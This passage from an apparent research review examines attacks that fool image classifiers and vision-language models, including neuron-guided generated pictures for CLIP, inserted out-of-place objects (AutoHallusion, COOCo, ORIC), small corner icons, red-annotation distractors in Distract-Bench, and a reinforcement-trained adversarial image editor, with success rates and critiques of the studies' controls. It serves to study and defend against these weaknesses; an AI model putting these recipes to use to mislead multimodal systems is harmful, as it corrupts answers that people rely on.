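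These second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. In layer 9, replacing them all with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Doing the same with the neurons' activations left it at 52.3%, because later parts of the network compensated.

A neuron's effect also points in roughly the same direction whatever the image, so it can be approximated by

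$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

where the direction *r* and the constant *b* belong to the neuron and only the number *x* changes with the image. For layer 9, this direction accounted for just 48.2% of the variation in the effects. Even so, CLIP's accuracy barely changed when the researchers substituted the approximation for the real effects, so the discarded part seems to matter little for classification.

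Because *r* lies in the space shared with texts, it can be written as a sum of word embeddings:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j \gamma_{n,j}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

The words $t_j$ come from a list of the 30,000 most common English words, and an algorithm gives nonzero weights γ to at most 128 of them. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the neuron had its largest effects on pictures of cars and boats. When a yacht activates the neuron, the neuron moves the embedding partly towards cars.

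### From neurons to generated pictures

An attack needs a correct class $c_1$ and a wrong class $c_2$. The difference between their text embeddings, $v=M_{\text{text}}(c_2)-M_{\text{text}}(c_1)$, is the direction in which an image embedding must move for CLIP to change its answer. Gandelsman and colleagues took the set $\mathcal N$ of 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions were most closely aligned with *v*, whether they pointed towards the wrong class or away from it. Every word *j* then received a contribution score:

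$$s_j=\sum_{n\in\mathcal N}\gamma_{n,j}\,(r_n\cdot v)$$

A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that push the model towards the wrong class. In the researchers' example, the correct class is "cat", the wrong class is "dog" and one misleading word is "elephant". Suppose "elephant" has a weight of 0.4 in a neuron whose alignment with *v* is 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 in another whose alignment is 0.05 (these numbers are invented). Its score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05. A word that appears only in neurons that don't help tell cats from dogs scores about zero.

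The researchers removed synonyms for the wrong class and gave the 25 best remaining words to the language model LLaMA 3. They instructed it to write short image descriptions that mention a cat, never mention a dog, and include as many of the listed things as possible. They discarded any description that named the wrong class, picked ten of the rest at random, and used the image generator DeepFloyd IF to produce ten pictures of each. CLIP then classified each picture as a cat or a dog.

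The image generator could spoil the test by drawing a dog that nobody asked for, which would make "dog" a correct answer, or by leaving out the cat. The researchers therefore looked through the pictures and removed any that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. This makes the successes better established than SNAFUE's, because a person had checked that the label CLIP chose was false. However, the researchers did the checking themselves, and they knew which answer would count as a success.

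They measured success on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, in three attempts of 100 pictures each. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP. "Random neurons" is the same procedure started from 100 random neurons. "Similar words" skips the neurons and uses the words whose text embeddings are closest to *v*.

| Correct class → wrong class | Random neurons | Similar words | Second-order effects |
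|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The low rates for random neurons show that cluttered or badly drawn pictures are rarely enough to fool CLIP, and that the choice of objects matters. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the answer also support this, since the added objects contributed most to the wrong label in the published examples.

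The neurons' own contribution is less certain for some pairs. For bird to frog, the three attempts averaged 8.0 with a standard deviation of 4.5, so they are not clearly better than the 5.0 from similar words. The result for dog to deer is much more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. However, a high-scoring word could name something that often appears with deer. CLIP would then be relying on context, as a person might with a blurry picture, rather than confusing unrelated concepts.

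### How close this comes to a copy/paste attack

As in the bee example, the added objects are unrelated to the correct class and were found through the model's internals, and the model's answer names something that isn't in the picture. CLIP ViT-B/32 is a transformer, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks.

One difference is that the generator creates each picture from scratch, without a host image, so nobody can remove the elephant and check whether CLIP would have recognised that particular cat. The comparison with random neurons partly makes up for this, but only on average.

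The choice between two labels makes a bigger difference. In the averaging example, *w* was the added object's weight, *a* the similarity between the wrong and correct classes, and *b* and *c* their similarities to the added object. The wrong label beats the correct one when

$$\frac{w}{1-w}>\frac{1-a}{b-c}$$

If *b* is greater than *c*, some weight will satisfy this. In the bee example, "fly" also had to score higher than "traffic light", which required *b* − *c* to exceed 1 − *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.7, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2. With two labels, the attack succeeds once the added object has more than 75% of the weight. With a third label for the added object, the attack never succeeds, because the answer changes directly from the correct class to the added object as that object's weight increases.

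CLIP would therefore probably give an unsurprising answer, such as "elephant", for some of the pictures that fooled it if the list of labels included that answer. Generated pictures also make large weights easier to reach because the added objects can fill most of the frame, unlike SNAFUE's small patches.

Most attempts also failed. On average across the five pairs, about 10 pictures in 100 fooled CLIP. Removing unsuitable pictures may have lowered this figure, because the results are still counted out of 100 rather than out of the pictures that remained. The figure can't be compared directly with the 6.9% for SNAFUE, which is the share of patches that worked at least half the time. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that interactions between neurons reduce the success rate, because a neuron that pushes towards the wrong label may stay inactive when another pushes the opposite way. They also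 mention failures of the language model and the image generator, so better generators might raise the rate without any change in CLIP.

*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) shows how much the misclassification rate can depend on the classifier and the image generator. It describes pictures made with Midjourney from prompts containing words that tend to cause errors. A ResNet101 misclassified 72.9% of 48 such pictures of animals. But it also misclassified 29.3% of pictures made with random words, which means that many generated pictures were hard for it even without deliberately chosen words. It misclassified 42.0% of photographs with similar content found through Google, which suggests that oddities of generated images were not the only cause of the errors.

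### Larger encoders and sparse autoencoders

Gandelsman and colleagues repeated their neuron analysis, but not their attack, on a larger encoder, ViT-L/14. Second-order effects were weaker in that model and spread over more layers. Whether this makes the larger model harder to fool is unknown.

Later research has mostly studied the features of sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. Each feature is meant to represent a single concept. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples in which CLIP's neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, while the autoencoder's features respond to one attribute, such as blond hair or the presence of text.

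Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used this method in *From What to How* to look for mistakes in four CLIP encoders, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. Their autoencoders had 30,000 directions, at most 64 of which were active for any image. They multiplied activations by gradients to estimate how much each direction contributes to the similarity between an image and a label, much as Carter and colleagues had done for their activation atlases.

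For each class, they recorded how large these contributions normally are. They then looked at photographs of other things that scored highly for the class, and flagged any direction that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual. This turned up more than 220 failure cases. Some came from text in the picture or from accidental cues. Others came from ambiguous labels, which a better image encoder alone would not fix. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "Egyptian cat" can match pictures that have more to do with Egypt than with cats.

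The larger encoders were consistently better at separating true members of a class from these misleading photographs. That is mildly encouraging, but Dreyer and colleagues used existing photographs, without inserting anything into them or searching for combinations of objects.

They did confirm one cue by editing images. A classifier trained on the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP had learned to treat a red background as a sign that a skin lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers added red to the pictures, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. An attacker could do the same with objects by finding an embedding direction that favours the wrong class and pasting in a photograph that activates it.

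Nobody appears to have published a search for CLIP that uses the model's embeddings to choose natural photographs of objects and then pastes them into host images, as Casper and colleagues did with SNAFUE for a ResNet18. Qraitem and colleagues searched real images and controlled for occlusion, but used logos and text. Gandelsman and colleagues used unrelated objects, but never pasted one into an existing photograph. The two methods could be combined quite easily. The contribution scores give a list of misleading words for any pair of classes, and CLIP can retrieve photographs that match those words. These could be pasted into photographs of the correct class, with a blank patch as a control and all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible answers, to test whether CLIP makes the same kind of mistake as the network that misclassified an image as a fly.

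## Out-of-place objects shown to models that answer in text

A generative vision-language model shown a bee and a traffic light can mention both, so researchers can't test it just by which of two labels it picks. Most have instead asked about objects that don't fit their scene, such as a cooking pot in an office. The pot and the office are about as unrelated as the bee and the traffic light, but the model usually errs differently, by answering that there is no pot or by reporting something an office would normally contain.

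Researchers obtain these mismatches in two ways. Some edit an object into a picture, which lets them vary the object and keep the rest of the scene the same, but leaves visible seams and odd lighting. Others use an unedited photograph and ask about an object that already fits it poorly. This avoids traces of editing, but they can change the object only by changing the question, and the new object may be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the scene.

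### How AutoHallusion builds its pictures

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, automated the first approach. They started with a photograph from COCO, or with a scene that an image generator drew from the tested model's own description. They then used text alone to find out what the model's language component expects in such a scene, and picked the object that contradicts those expectations most:

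$$q^*=\arg\max_{q}\sum_{c\in C} d\big(f(c,q),\,y_q\big)$$

Here *C* is the set of things in the scene, and *f*(*c*, *q*) is the language component's answer about object *q* given only that *c* is present. The true answer is $y_q$, and *d* is large when *f*(*c*, *q*) disagrees with $y_q$. For an office, the selected object might be a cooking pot.

The researchers cut the object out of its picture and stitched it onto the scene. They chose stitching over inpainting, in which an image generator redraws part of a picture, to make sure the object was there. In the generated scenes, the inserted picture was 200 pixels wide and the scene was 1,024 pixels wide, so the object covered at most 4% of the scene's area.

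They also tried two other strategies. In paired insertion, they added one of two objects that usually go together, such as a coffee maker and coffee beans, and asked about the other. In removal, they erased an object that people would strongly expect in the scene, such as the keyboard in front of a monitor.

Each picture came with a series of questions. Some asked whether an object was present, and these were asked first on their own and then after a caption the model had written. Others asked about relative positions. The researchers looked for wrong answers and for answers that contradicted each other or the model's caption. A contradiction reveals an error even if faulty editing has made the expected answer unreliable. GPT-4V judged the answers, including its own, and 92.6% of its judgements were correct in a manual check of the successful cases.

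The table shows the results for inserting unrelated objects. All five models are more than two years old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Any failure, generated scenes | Wrong about presence, generated scenes | Wrong about presence, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V Turbo | 96.0% | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.0% | 75.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3 | 97.4% | 81.5% | 91.3% |
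| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.7% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| miniGPT-4 | 98.1% | 89.8% | 90.5% |

Failure rates also depended on the type of question. When unrelated objects were inserted into generated scenes, GPT-4V failed in 93.0% of cases when asked whether an object was present and 78.1% when asked about its position, counting contradictions as well as wrong answers. When objects were removed, it failed in 69.5% of cases on presence and 85.5% on position. Asking whether the keyboard is left of the monitor implies that there is a keyboard, which may explain why models did badly on such questions after the object was removed.

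### What the 97.7% and 98.7% count

Wu and colleagues report overall success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on photographs. These figures average the "any failure" rate over the five models and all three strategies, so a third of the cases involve no insertion, and in another third the question is about an object that was not inserted.

The rates are also high because an attack appears to count as successful if the model fails just one of a series of questions. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of six questions wrongly, independently of the others, it will fail at least once in 88% of cases. Wu and colleagues needed about 2.5 questions on average to produce a failure.

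The questions also never ask the model to name the inserted object. A model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a cooking pot may have overlooked the pot or misidentified it as something else, such as a bowl. The results don't separate these two errors.

The experiments have no baseline on unedited pictures, so they don't show how often a model would fail the same series of questions anyway. The nearest substitute is a test in which the researchers inserted different kinds of object into scenes shown to GPT-4V.

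| Inserted object | Any failure | Wrong about presence | Wrong about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen not to fit the scene | 96.0% | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| Chosen at random | 98.5% | 50.5% | 74.9% |
| Chosen to fit the scene | 93.0% | 27.5% | 70.9% |

The overall failure rate hardly depends on whether the object fits the scene, so most of the failures have nothing to do with objects being out of place. The rate of errors about position doesn't depend on it either. But errors about whether the object is present are 34.5 percentage points more common when it doesn't fit, which is the best evidence in the study that an odd setting makes an object harder to report. This difference could also appear if the scene had no effect on what the model sees. A model that can't make out a small object might guess from the scene, and it would then be right when the object fits and wrong when it doesn't.

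GPT-4V made fewer errors when the inserted object was larger, which suggests that it often failed to detect the object. It was wrong about whether the object was present in 78.5% of cases when the inserted picture was 100 pixels wide, and in 43.5% when it was 400 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder rather than to the model's reasoning. In the averaging account of copy/paste attacks, by contrast, enlarging the inserted object makes it more disruptive.

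On the pictures made for GPT-4V, Gemini's error rate on questions about whether an object was present was 66.5%, compared with 75.5% on pictures made for Gemini itself. MiniGPT-4's was 61.8%, compared with 89.8% on its own pictures, and Claude 3's hardly changed. Many of the altered images therefore fooled more than one model, but without error rates on the unedited images, we can't tell how many of these errors the inserted objects caused.

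### Replacing an object and asking for its name

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) gave models the coordinates of a region in an image and asked them to name the object there. Naming the object is closer to what a copy/paste test needs. They took COCO photographs with one marked object, such as a laptop in an office, and used inpainting to replace it with something of similar real-world size that fitted the scene well, moderately or poorly. As a control, they also replaced it with a new object of the same kind.

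Averaged over six models, accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for replacements of the same kind. It was about 50% for objects of a different kind that fitted the scene well, and about 40% for those that fitted moderately or poorly. Most of the drop came with the change to a different kind of object, and only about ten points with a worse fit.

The same-kind control shows that inpainting alone does little harm, but it doesn't show that the new objects were equally easy to draw or name. The scoring was also strict, requiring a similarity of about 0.9 between the CLIP text embeddings of the answer and the correct name. When the object was a car, "police car" counted as wrong and "car door" as right.

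In a second experiment, Merlo and colleagues covered everything around the object with random noise. This gives better evidence that the scene interferes, because the object's own pixels were unchanged. For most kinds of object, accuracy was highest with moderate noise, but for those that fitted the scene poorly, such as a large piece of ham on an office desk, it kept rising as the noise increased.

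In a closer study of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, wrong answers about objects that fit the scene poorly were less related to the scene than wrong answers about objects that fit it well. This difference disappeared when noise covered the object. The model seems to use what it can see of the object, even when it gets the name wrong, and to rely on the scene when it can see little of the object.

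Merlo and colleagues also measured how the language model divides its attention between the object and its surroundings:

$$r=\frac{a_{\text{object}}}{a_{\text{surroundings}}}$$

where each *a* is the total attention weight on that part of the picture while the model produces the name. Objects that fitted poorly received more attention than those that fitted well, mainly in layers 7 to 15, and this was true even when the model named them wrongly. An ordinary object can therefore attract extra attention just by being out of place, as an optimised patch does to a much greater degree. But for objects of a given kind, correct answers went with more attention to the object, so the extra attention seems to help the model more than it misleads it.

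### Traces of editing

Cutting and pasting leaves unnatural lighting, edges, sizes and positions. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave this as a reason for rendering their own scenes in a 3D engine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the editing is visible in their pictures. A model might therefore react to a hard edge around the cooking pot rather than to the pot being in an office.

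Such traces can also make the task easier. Merlo and colleagues found that when they replaced an object with an inpainted one of the same kind, answers matched the correct name and the image region slightly better than with the original. They suggest that artefacts may make an object stand out, or that the generator produces more typical examples.

To test whether editing caused the pattern, they repeated their analysis of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs of real rooms in which people had physically placed objects that did or did not belong. The model again paid more attention to the objects that did not belong, so editing alone is unlikely to have caused the pattern, although the check covered only one small model.

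Visible seams around an inserted object are a problem when a researcher concludes that the object's meaning caused the model's error, because the way it was inserted could have caused the error instead. The seams don't matter if the goal is only to fool the model, provided that a person would still answer correctly.

### An attacker that learns from the model's mistakes

Wu and colleagues chose objects based on the model's expectations in text, without checking which pictures confuse it. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained an image editor to find such pictures by trial and error. In one example, a model correctly gives the relative positions of a phone and a bottle, but gets the phone's position wrong once a canister appears nearby.

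An ordinary image editor was bad at adding distracting objects. When the researchers asked it to create a distraction for a question about where a bicycle was in relation to a boat, it added another bicycle, which made the question ambiguous. So they first trained the editor on edited pictures that had changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from right to wrong. A larger model had proposed the objects added to those pictures, and the researchers had rejected any that overlapped the objects in the question or shared their names.

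The editor then improved through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Its reward for each edited picture was

$$R=\begin{cases}1.0 & \text{queried objects preserved, and two wrong answers}\\ 0.2 & \text{queried objects preserved, and at least one right answer}\\ 0 & \text{queried objects not preserved}\end{cases}$$

An object counted as preserved if its region scored at least 0.3 on a measure of structural similarity, where identical regions score 1. This threshold is loose, so some edits may have changed the queried objects noticeably. Requiring two wrong answers is also a weaker test than it sounds, because the researchers turned off random sampling for this check, so the model should usually repeat its first answer.

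Before this stage, the editor had learned only to add objects, but it then began to use other methods. It recoloured a blue suitcase red, removed a bag, combined several edits, and sometimes changed pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Bao and colleagues do not report how often the attacks succeeded, either overall or for each method. Their work shows that edits found by a search can mislead a generative model, but not how often adding an ordinary object is enough to do so.

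They did measure the effect of training a model against the editor. In each of three rounds, they updated the editor, collected edited pictures about which the model answered correctly in three to seven of ten attempts, and trained the model on those pictures. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on unedited pictures.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unedited pictures | Trained against the editor |
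|---|---|---|---|
| V* (details and positions in large photographs) | 71.01 | 74.79 | 80.25 |
| HRBench-4K (high-resolution photographs) | 64.12 | 71.75 | 72.38 |
| HRBench-8K (higher resolution) | 64.88 | 70.62 | 71.50 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 77.12 | 79.75 | 80.00 |

On V*, training on edited pictures raised the score clearly more than training on unedited ones. On questions about relative position, the kind the editor was trained on, edited pictures raised the score from 73.68 to 78.95, while unedited pictures had no effect. On the other three tests in the table, training on unedited pictures accounts for about nine tenths of the gain.

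Edited pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also helped train other models. Training on them raised the V* score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 78.99 to 86.55, compared with 81.93 after training on unedited pictures. But none of these tests uses newly edited pictures, so they don't show how well a trained model would resist the editor or any other attacker.

### The missing copy/paste search

No published study seems to have run a targeted copy/paste search on a generative vision-language model, as SNAFUE did on classifiers. Existing studies each do only part of this. AutoHallusion inserts unrelated objects, but not to elicit a particular wrong name. Bao and colleagues search for pictures that fool the model, but their image editor can alter the scene in almost any way. Merlo and colleagues ask the model to name objects, but they chose replacements by how well they fit the scene, not by their effect on the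 model.

This matters because successful natural patches are rare. Casper and colleagues used a classifier's own activations to guide their search, yet found almost none that reliably made the classifier label clothing as something traffic-related. If generative models have similar weaknesses, a test using a few hundred objects chosen because they look odd in an office would probably miss them.

It is also harder to search for a patch that fools a model that answers in text. A classifier gives a score for "fly" on every image, so a search can use that score to find patches that bring the model closer to that answer. A generative model replies in free text, and most failed attempts would produce "bee", which doesn't show whether a patch came close. A researcher with access to the model could instead track the probability it gives to "fly", but would have to choose the question carefully. "What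 insect is this?" rules out "traffic light" as a sensible answer, while "What is in this picture?" lets the model name both objects.

### Unedited photographs with objects that fit poorly

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used the second design, asking whether an object is present in photographs from COCO, and included both forms of contextual incongruity. In one example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office. In another, it reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

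The researchers began with 50 questions from POPE, an existing set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. They changed the object in each question but kept the photograph and the correct answer. For a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle", which was also in the picture but less expected there. For a field with a cow, they replaced "truck" with "sheep", which was also absent but more plausible.

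They scored the answers by F1, which combines two quantities. For the answer "yes", precision *P* is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of present objects that it reports:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They calculated the same score for "no" and averaged the two. The four models they tested scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones. The models' accuracy on the new questions was 56% to 60%, not much better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

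However, the original questions were unusually easy. The same four models scored only 87 to 89 on a larger set of POPE questions. The researchers also wrote the replacement questions by hand to be difficult. The fall of about 40 points therefore shows that questions this difficult exist, but it exaggerates the typical effect.

Li and colleagues automated the choice of objects for the full benchmark. To find objects that were present but fit the scene poorly, they ranked the labelled objects in each photograph by area and took candidates from the smaller half. They then gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, but not the photograph, and kept the candidates it did not predict would be present. To find plausible absent objects, they used CLIP to retrieve a similar photograph and kept the absent objects whose names best matched that photograph. This gave 1,000 questions about present objects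 and 1,000 about absent ones.

| Model | POPE F1 | ORIC F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 |
| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.00 | 74.83 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (object detector) | 84.99 | 72.48 |
| OWLv2 (object detector) | 86.53 | 72.02 |

The drop was 8 to 15 points for every system in the table. Qwen3-VL-8B missed 25% of the objects that were present and reported 15% of those that were absent. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were present. The better models were more likely to overlook an unexpected object than to report an expected one that was absent.

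GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025, are the newest models tested in these studies. The best models of 2026 are much stronger in general, so they may well make fewer of these errors.

### How much of the drop comes from the scene

Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall on the 50 paired questions, because the photographs were identical. But the paired questions ask about different objects, and one object in a photograph can be harder to recognise than another. The question about a sheep in a picture of a cow also tests whether the model can tell two similar animals apart, which would be difficult in any setting.

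Size is the most obvious difference in the full benchmark, since the present objects come from the smaller half. Large objects make up 14.0% of present objects in ORIC and 37.4% in POPE. The published results by size suggest that size explains only part of the drop. If POPE had the same mix of sizes as ORIC, the share of present objects that Qwen3-VL-8B finds would fall from about 89% to 86%, but on ORIC it finds only 75%. For GPT-5, size accounts for about 3 points of the 16-point drop. But the size categories are broad, so ORIC's objects could still be smaller within each category.

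A further control compared the chosen objects with objects picked at random.

| Model | Present objects found: random / chosen | Absent objects reported: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% / 71.9% | 3.9% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% / 74.3% | 2.9% / 16.1% |

Choosing absent objects that suit the scene thus made false reports four to six times as common. This is strong evidence that the choice of object matters, but it doesn't prove that the scene caused the errors. CLIP scores how well an object's name matches the picture, and the score may be high because the object would belong there or because something in the picture looks like it. In the second case, the error would be closer to the visual confusion suspected in the bee example.

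Mistakes in COCO's labels don't explain much of the drop. The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found six faulty ones. They considered the incongruity strong in only 169 of the other 294 and borderline in 125, so a stricter choice of questions might produce a larger effect.

### Training on 600 questions

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind, made from different photographs. For each question, the model wrote eight answers with reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. This training raised the model's F1 score on ORIC from 79.55 to 82.79. Asking the model to reason step by step without this training lowered its score slightly, to 78.46, so the improvement did not come just from writing out the reasoning.

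Nearly all of the gain came from the model reporting fewer absent objects. After training, it reported 10% of them instead of 15%. It still missed 24% of the objects that were present, compared with 25% before, so the training did little to keep inserted objects from going unnoticed.

The score also rose from 87.48 to 90.49 on 200 questions from AMBER, a test about objects, their attributes and their relations. It stayed about the same on 200 questions about illusions and figures. The experiment had no control model trained on 600 ordinary questions. Since training on unedited pictures produced most of the gains in several of Bao and colleagues' tests, some of the improvement here may not come from the out-of-place objects.

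### How people recognise out-of-place objects

None of the studies of generative models above reports how accurately people answer the same questions. Li and colleagues had people label 200 ORIC questions, but used the labels as a second answer key. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.63 against that key, about the same as its score against COCO's labels on the full benchmark.

Bomatter and colleagues tested people with computer-generated scenes of furnished apartments. They made objects float 25 centimetres above their usual place, put them in unlikely rooms, such as a microwave in a bathroom, or enlarged them up to four times. Viewers saw a box marking the object's position for one second, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. With 400 people in each experiment, this produced about 67,000 answers.

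People also used the scene, recognising objects better in normal surroundings than against a plain background, especially when the objects were small. *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior* (Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2026) concludes that some vision-language models reproduce the way human recognition depends on context. People as well as models therefore rely on the scene, which is often sensible when an object is hard to see.

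A 200-millisecond glimpse is the wrong standard for deciding whether a model has been fooled, though it is useful for studying human vision. Someone with more time to look at the office could search the desk, find the cooking pot and name it. Bomatter and colleagues gave a separate group unlimited viewing time, but only for objects in normal surroundings, to collect acceptable names. To settle whether generative models are fooled, we still need to compare them with people who have unlimited time to look at the same out-of-place objects.

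## Irrelevant visual content added to questions

An inserted object can cause a model to answer wrongly even when the question isn't about that object. In the experiments below, researchers added irrelevant content to a picture or beside it, leaving the evidence for the answer visible and the correct answer unchanged. If a model answers correctly before the addition but wrongly after it, either the added content or the way researchers inserted it must have caused the error.

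### A small icon in the corner

In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) pasted an unrelated icon, 40 pixels square, into a random corner of each picture in HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to expose answers that the picture does not support. The icons came from a pool of 50 and covered nothing the questions depended on.

Adding the icon lowered the accuracy of three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each trained further by a different method. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.9% with standard reinforcement learning, and from 64.2% to 60.0% with a variant that gives visual information more weight in training. It fell from 66.6% to 63.2% with RECAP, the researchers' own method, which gives more credit to reasoning steps where the model looks back at the image. The RECAP version was still the most accurate, but its accuracy fell almost as much as that of the others.

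The loss of about four points is notable because the icons weren't chosen to mislead. Input length can't explain it, since pasting an icon over existing pixels doesn't make the input longer. But the test had no control with a blank square in the same corner, so we can't tell how much of the loss depends on what the icon showed.

An object already in the picture can have a similar effect. Kang and colleagues attributed about 15% of the RECAP model's remaining errors on HallusionBench to conspicuous but irrelevant objects, such as a clock in a picture when the question was about the number of tables.

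### Objects that suggest another answer

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) chose their insertions more deliberately. They started with 4,050 ImageNet photographs, each showing one main object from one of nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. An image generator then added one to four objects to each photograph. Some of these suited the main object, like a birdcage beside a bird, some suited a different class, like a birdcage beside a vehicle, and some, such as umbrellas and suitcases, had no strong link to any class. People checked that the main object was still there and that nothing covered it.

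The models had to classify the main object. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost the most accuracy when the added objects suited a different class. Objects that suited the main object did little or no harm. The same generator made both sets of pictures at the same size, so traces of editing are unlikely to explain the difference. Adding larger objects or more of them also did more harm.

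A model that answered "bird" for a vehicle beside an empty birdcage would make nearly the same mistake as the classifier that answered "fly" for a bee and a traffic light, because neither picture contains the thing named. Unlike traffic lights and flies, however, birdcages and birds are obviously connected. Bae and colleagues picked objects by association and did not search for surprising ones that cause mistakes.

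A language model listed every visual attribute that Qwen3-VL mentioned in its written reasoning and assigned each one to either the main object or an added one. Qwen3-VL's answer was right more than 97% of the time when less than 20% of the attributes belonged to added objects, and almost never right when more than half did.

What a model writes about an added object influences its answer, so this pattern doesn't arise only because a model that has already settled on the wrong object goes on to describe it. Accuracy rose when the researchers prevented the final answer from drawing on the parts of the reasoning that described added objects, and fell when they blocked the descriptions of the main object instead. Telling models to identify the main object first and to reason only from its attributes raised accuracy slightly, by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

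### Distract-Bench and its misleading notes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, used distractors designed to mislead a model's reasoning. Their test set, Distract-Bench, started with 800 questions with pictures, taken from two collections of visual mathematics problems and one covering many academic subjects. People designed distractors for 100 of these questions by hand. Each distractor had to be meaningful, true and irrelevant to the correct answer, and could also point towards a plausible wrong answer.

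For each remaining question, the language model GPT-5.5 described the picture, retrieved three similar handmade examples and wrote instructions for an edit. The image generator GPT-Image2 then made the edit. People inspected every edited picture and kept 506.

In one example given to GPT-5.5, the question asks which group of cats matches a detailed description. The distractor is a red oval drawn around a wrong group and labeled "Five Cats". That group does contain five cats, but they don't match the rest of the description.

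Many items in Distract-Bench are charts, diagrams or mathematics problems, though some are everyday scenes. The instructions specified bright red annotations by default. The added content is therefore closer to the written words that mislead CLIP than to a photograph of an unrelated object.

Sun and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell, and also divided the accuracy with distractors by the original accuracy to get a score they call relative robustness. To see whether the distractor had entered a model's reasoning, they counted the answers that mentioned it. Their harmful reference rate is

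$$\mathrm{HFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(1-c_i)$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the output for question *i* mentions the distractor, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and both are otherwise 0. It is the share of all *N* questions on which the model mentioned the distractor and got the answer wrong.

The table includes the least and most affected of five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which are MMR1 and OpenVLThinker.

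| Model | Original accuracy | With distractor | Drop in points | Wrong answers mentioning it | Right answers mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 | 33.8% | 13.7% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 | 36.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 | 50.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 | 67.7% | 32.2% |
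| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 | 43.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 53.4% | 9.1% |

Every model mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in right ones, but the distractor did not necessarily cause all those errors. GPT-5's harmful reference rate was 11.3%, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so it would probably have got many of those questions wrong anyway. Models may also be more likely to mention irrelevant parts of an image when they have difficulty solving the problem.

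The smallest drops are hard to interpret. A loss of 1.2 points on 506 questions is about six questions, and the image generator could have caused a few errors by making slight changes to small labels that the human checkers didn't notice. Redrawing the same pictures without a distractor would have shown how often this happens.

### Does explicit reasoning make distraction worse?

In Distract-Bench, all six reasoning models that had a non-reasoning counterpart lost more accuracy to distractors than that counterpart did. But they are not more fragile in general. When Sun and colleagues degraded the pictures for the same 506 questions in 20 ways, including noise, blur and fog, the reasoning models' relative robustness was 1.3 points higher on average than their counterparts', whereas with distractors it was 5.0 points lower.

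Sun's group suggests that once a model has picked up an irrelevant cue, a long chain of reasoning can build on it. This is plausible, but the experiment compares models with different training, not one model with and without written reasoning. Every model received the same open-ended prompt, so the non-reasoning models could also reason in writing. The extra training may have made the reasoning models more inclined to treat everything in a picture as a clue. The gap between the two Qwen3-VL models is also small, about 14 questions.

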